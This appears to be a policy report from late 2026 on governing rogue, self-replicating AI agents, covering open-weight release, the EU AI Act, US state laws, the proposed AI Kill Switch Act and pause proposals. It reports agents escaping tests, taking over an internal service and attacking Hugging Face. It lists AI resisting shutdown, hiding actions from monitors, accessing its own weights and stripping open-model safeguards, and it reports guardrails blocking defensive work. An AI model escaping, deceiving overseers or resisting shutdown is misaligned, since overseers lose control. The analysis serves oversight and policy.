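An identifier could help with agents that nobody is supervising. Each agent would carry a cryptographic credential linking it to a responsible organisation, and websites would check the credential before letting the agent open an account or spend money. If the organisation reported the agent missing, the issuer could cancel the credential, which would cut off the agent's access to websites that checked. This would work best for agents that companies lost by accident. A criminal's agent could steal a credential or pretend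 to be a person, and an identifier does not stop anyone from breaking into a machine.

The evidence for identifiers is weaker than for any other control here. They would also help little until many websites required them, and a website that required them early would turn away legitimate customers.

### Using AI for defence

Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic has worked with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, on using AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Anthropic also notes that much harm comes from publicly known flaws that only some owners have repaired. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, warns that AI could find flaws faster than defenders can repair them.

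MalwareTech argues against fighting AI with AI. Automated hacking attempts are not new, and an empty server already receives hundreds of thousands of them a day. The advice is useful for an organisation that buys an AI security product before changing its default passwords. It is less convincing against a worm that changes its methods, because people may need AI to analyse thousands of different attacks quickly enough.

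Simple monitoring without AI might do a lot to limit replication. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly compares the environments used in replication tests to "soft jelly" and says that even a medium level of monitoring would make the results look much less frightening. Neither Palisade nor the Toronto team tested this, but researchers could easily do so by repeating the same runs with ordinary intrusion alarms and measuring how many copies survived.

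### How long before open models catch up

A company that sells access to a model can refuse requests, limit how much a customer uses it and close the account. It loses these controls once it publishes the weights. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but Chris Canal told Engadget that "basically any strategy you Google" for removing such safeguards works. He based this on his company's research with FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, and said that nobody yet has a robust way to stop an open-weight model from acting as a worm.

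IAPS cites an estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. Chinese companies publish several of the strongest open-weight models, so the estimate is also a rough guide to the gap between open and closed models. IAPS also cites a British government assessment that AI hacking capabilities double every four months. At that rate, a model seven months behind would have about 30% of the leading model's hacking ability.

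The gap depends on the task. In Palisade's replication tests, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B did as well as GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released only two months before Palisade published its results. But it did far worse than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was slightly older than GPT-5.4.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws and turn them into working attacks without expert help. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* reports that the company gave access only to a limited number of companies. If Chinese models lag by seven months, a comparable one would appear around November 2026. Seven months is enough time to repair a widely used program, but hospitals can take years to install repairs. Worms that run on household devices might take longer to reach that level, because the first comparable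 open model could be far too large to run on a television.

### Whether to restrict open-weight models

The main argument for restricting open-weight models is that a developer cannot recall published weights, whereas it can take a closed model offline after discovering that the model is good at spreading.

As a compromise, a developer could release a model in stages, first offering it only through its own servers and publishing the weights later. In the meantime, software makers could use the model to find and fix flaws in their products, and the developer could still decide not to publish the weights. The delay would help most with software that companies can update quickly, and would barely help with a router that nobody can repair.

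Supporters of openness can cite Hugging Face's experience in July. The company asked leading American AI systems to analyse an attack on it, but their safety guardrails blocked the request, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot’s rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers*. Hugging Face used a Chinese model instead. Defensive work often involves the same code as an attack, and a filter may not be able to distinguish them. A defender with an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't need another company's permission to use it in an emergency.

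AI companies could solve part of this problem by approving trusted defenders in advance. But a small charity or school is unlikely to be approved before an attack, and would find it hard to apply during one. Open weights also let outsiders check how dangerous a model is, as Palisade did with Qwen but could not do with Claude.

Restricting a model's release makes most sense when the model could do something dangerous that public models cannot yet do. Withholding a model that is no better at spreading than GLM-5.2 would deprive defenders of a tool while barely hindering attackers. A model that could run on cheap devices and complete Anthropic's replication test without help would be a much stronger candidate for delay. It is hard to determine before release whether a model can do this, because someone may later write a better harness for the same weights.

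### What one country could achieve

If the United States alone stopped its developers from publishing powerful models, attackers could use Chinese ones instead. The restriction would delay public access to a new American ability by about the estimated seven months, provided that Chinese developers reached it and published the weights. It would not delay access to abilities that Chinese open-weight models already have.

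American politicians have also proposed restrictions on Chinese models. Freedom Bunker reports that Senators Cassidy and Rosen want a public list of models from adversarial countries, and government agencies would need an exemption to use any model on it. This might protect agencies from models they don't trust, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from running GLM-5.2. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that secretly carry out large-scale distillation, which is training a model on the answers of another company's model. Stopping this could lengthen the lag if Chinese developers depend on it, but they could still publish the models they build.

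Freedom Bunker suspects Anthropic of using its replication research to build a case against open-weight models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in doing so, because it sells access to closed models that compete with free ones. But Amodei wrote in July that the company had never advocated banning them. Anthropic says it wants mandatory safety tests and controls on exporting chips to China. Chip controls might slow the training of large Chinese models, but would do little about models that people can already download.

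A country has more power over the devices sold in its shops and the cloud companies inside its borders than over what foreign developers publish. A large country's rules might also improve devices elsewhere, since manufacturers may find it cheaper to make one secure version for everyone. Until they do, domestic rules would lower a worm's success rate at home, but it could still grow on unprotected devices abroad and attack from there.

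## Laws, public bodies and agreements

Many early controls cost money or slow a company down, so some companies will skip them unless a government requires them. By December 2026 the European Union and several American states had passed laws for developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models. The US Congress had many bills before it but had passed no such law, and the main national agreement was voluntary.

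### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest duties for models on companies that offer "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in the EU. It presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

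CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies following the code must always assess four risks: loss of control, harmful manipulation, offensive hacking, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which it must justify to the EU's AI Office.

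The code calls for lighter tests throughout development, while the full assessment is due before the model goes on the market. This matters because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI hadn't released. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Lawyers disagree on this, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

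The Act exempts some research, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing people familiar with the Commission's plans, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That reading seems sensible, since a company that asks thousands of agents to practise hacking can foresee that some might attack outsiders. If regulators or courts reject it, the Act will do little to regulate a model during the months when it is most dangerous.

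The AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the escapes. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A reporting duty doesn't help when nobody at the company has noticed the incident.

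The Commission has so far only asked questions, but Bloomberg reported in December that it planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

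The California law covers internal use more clearly than the European one, but it defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to produce such deception. The July attack injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents' deception met those conditions.

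New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to report an incident within 72 hours. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier developers. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes a growing patchwork of state standards, and members of Congress disagree about whether federal rules should replace them.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would originally have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits, transparency and incident reporting. Trahan has since outlined a version that keeps stricter state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. That would cover recursive self-improvement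 inside companies, which a check before release could easily miss. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

### The proposed kill switch

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. In late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

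The bill would apply to AI systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in rented computing power. A company would have to comply only if it offered the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would need to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. It would also have 15 days to report any of these incidents:

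- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- it hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

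The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to act after determining that such an incident had occurred. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would have no switch of its own, and officials could ask for something milder than a full shutdown, such as less computing power. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company with yearly sales of $20 billion would owe as much after 30 days as the EU's maximum fine.

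The bill might not have applied to the attack that prompted it. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was not selling the research model. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the exclusion arguably ended when the agents got out, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". Congress could fix this by including any incident that reaches computers outside the test, and by covering models that only the developer's staff use.

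The revenue test leaves another gap. A model released in March 2027 would have had no revenue in 2026, so on a literal reading the duty might not apply to it until 2028. The Secretary could change the definitions by rule.

A shutdown can work very well for a model that runs only on its developer's machines, and it also stops every harness that depends on the model. But an order to the developer can't stop a copy running on somebody else's computer. Officials would have to find that machine and deal with its owner, possibly in a country that won't cooperate.

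Semafor points out that a model might also hide its motives or disable the switch. Even if the model doesn't resist, a company has to know it is running to switch it off. In July, OpenAI at first overlooked one version of its research model.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop an intrusion. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns that companies might do the minimum the law requires and stop competing on safety. His first objection is strong for a system that has already spread. If copies doubled every three days, there would be 32 times as many by the time a company that took all 15 days made its report. His second objection is weaker, because the escapes of 2026 happened without any federal standard to lower companies' ambitions.

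### Who would act in an emergency

A 2025 RAND study of emergency preparedness by Somani and colleagues found problems at every stage of a response. They write that governments and companies have no shared definition of loss of control over AI and don't agree on its warning signs. Detection relies mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, which outsiders seldom check. Open-weight models are harder to monitor because anyone can modify and run them privately.

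Safety frameworks also lack clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. In July, OpenAI resumed its tests only days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. A written rule could have required a named senior person to approve the restart after reviewing what the agents had done.

The study recommends that developers write such rules and practise using them. It also recommends that governments consider mandatory reporting, protect employees who raise concerns, and keep better track of large computing resources. The researchers consider firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient, and warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant resources before anybody notices.

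In the United States, the kill-switch bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill offers no comparable remedy for a worm built from an open-weight model, because no single company could carry out the order. To stop it, somebody would have to coordinate cloud companies, internet providers and device owners. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a new group in the House, plans to respond rapidly to incidents, but its job would be to investigate them and advise Congress.

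Uuk and colleagues say monitoring and incident reporting are necessary but not enough, because people might be unable to detect, trace or recover from the worst cases. They advise regulators to fund more realistic tests and to judge a model more by its behavior than by its statements about itself. They also think regulators should not expect evidence of loss of control to be as mature as evidence of simpler risks, though they don't want money diverted from better-established dangers.

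### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

In his September essay on pacing AI development, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment.

METR has already had temporary access of this kind, for its study of four companies and at OpenAI after the attack. A permanent evaluator could do more, and might, for example, have questioned OpenAI's decision to resume testing. But a company might overrule an evaluator who can only give advice, and if it let evaluators in voluntarily, it can also ask them to leave. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told the Los Angeles Times that no single firm could realistically test for everything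 that might go wrong, so one team of evaluators would probably miss things too.

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. It relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety. In December AP still described it as voluntary, and Congress had not made audits compulsory. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, said that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Mandatory audits would also apply to companies that never signed or later changed their minds.

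The table compares how far the main measures reach.

| Measure | Internal use | Open-weight models | Developers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disputed for models still in testing | Applies to the most capable, but can't recall published weights | Applies if they offer the model in the EU |
| California's law | Large developers must assess and report catastrophic risk | Applies to developers above the threshold, with the same problem | Hard to enforce against a company with no business in California |
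| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Leaves out models the company doesn't offer to others | Could stop a company's hosted version, not other people's copies | Some could qualify, but an order might be hard to enforce |
| White House accord | Depends on what companies show their auditors | No binding limits | Only six American companies signed |

Most of these rules don't cover small models. In Palisade's experiment, a model with 27 billion weights copied itself from server to server. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token, a model of that size would reach the EU's threshold only after training on about 62 trillion tokens. The kill-switch bill's threshold of $100 million is higher still, since that buys up to about 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations on H100s at $2 an hour. These thresholds are a sensible way to find the models most likely to outwit people, but a poor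 way to find those that could become worms.

Lowering the thresholds would give regulators more models to oversee. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed it would apply to 5–15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might soon pass even the existing threshold. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. A test of whether a model can spread would identify worms better than a count of operations, but someone would have to run it on many more models.

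### Whether to slow development

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in September to ban superintelligence. The House version, described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, would forbid anyone to train or modify systems above 10<sup>25</sup> operations until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Some reckless violations could lead to 20 years in prison. Both bills are in committee.

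The best argument for slowing down is that other controls take time. Regulators have to hire specialists, companies have to find out why training produces bad behaviour, and owners have to replace insecure devices. If nobody could defeat a rogue AI once it had spread worldwide, this work would have to be done before it spread. Phil Aroneanu, who runs a new campaign to halt all frontier development, says a pause would also give Congress time to write good laws.

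Amodei wants a slower pace partly so that researchers can learn from current models, but the House bill would ban fine-tuning, or further training, during the pause. This might prevent researchers from retraining a model to remove dangerous behaviour. An exception for safety research would help, but companies would have an incentive to call other work safety research.

A pause would also delay useful AI. Suppose that a one-year pause delayed new medicines and a million people died as a result. Counting only the 8.2 billion people alive today, the pause would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.012 percentage points to save as many lives as were lost. That is a tenth of the total risk if the risk is 0.12%, as the median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study estimated, and about one part in 1,600 if it is 20%, as the worried group estimated. The million deaths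 are only an illustration, and the estimates cover existential catastrophes of every kind, but the comparison shows why people who disagree about the risk also disagree about a pause.

A pause might not lower the risk at all if development continued elsewhere. By one estimate, Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, so a one-year American pause could put Chinese developers ahead. That might not happen if they depend on copying American models or can't get enough chips.

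Export policy therefore affects how long the United States could pause without losing its lead. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted shipments of its H200. If each chip matched an H100, the approved chips would be enough for about 55 of the year-long training runs described earlier, each using 16,000 processors at full speed. In November the department acted against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries.

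Being first in AI may matter less than people assume. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that countries should care about the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents and misuse. If one country gains 100 units a year from AI but loses 40 to accidents, and another starts two years later with the same gains but loses only 10, the 2 countries' total net benefits are equal six years after the first one started.

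Jackson's argument is about futures between abundance and catastrophe. It wouldn't reassure a government that expected its rival to gain a decisive military advantage in those two years. Caution at home also wouldn't fully protect the slower country from a rogue AI that escaped in another country.

An agreement between the United States and China could ease some of this pressure. In September the two governments agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, and the US announced a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. The next exchange was due by November. Participants in RAND's exercise had wanted something similar. But a channel for incidents doesn't commit either country to slow down. To agree to that, each would need a way to check that the other wasn't secretly training stronger models. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a country could improve its algorithms without the other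 noticing.

A mandatory American pause looks unlikely soon. Trump opposes measures that might hinder the industry, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. Narrower bills have a better chance. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports bipartisan interest in several areas but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.
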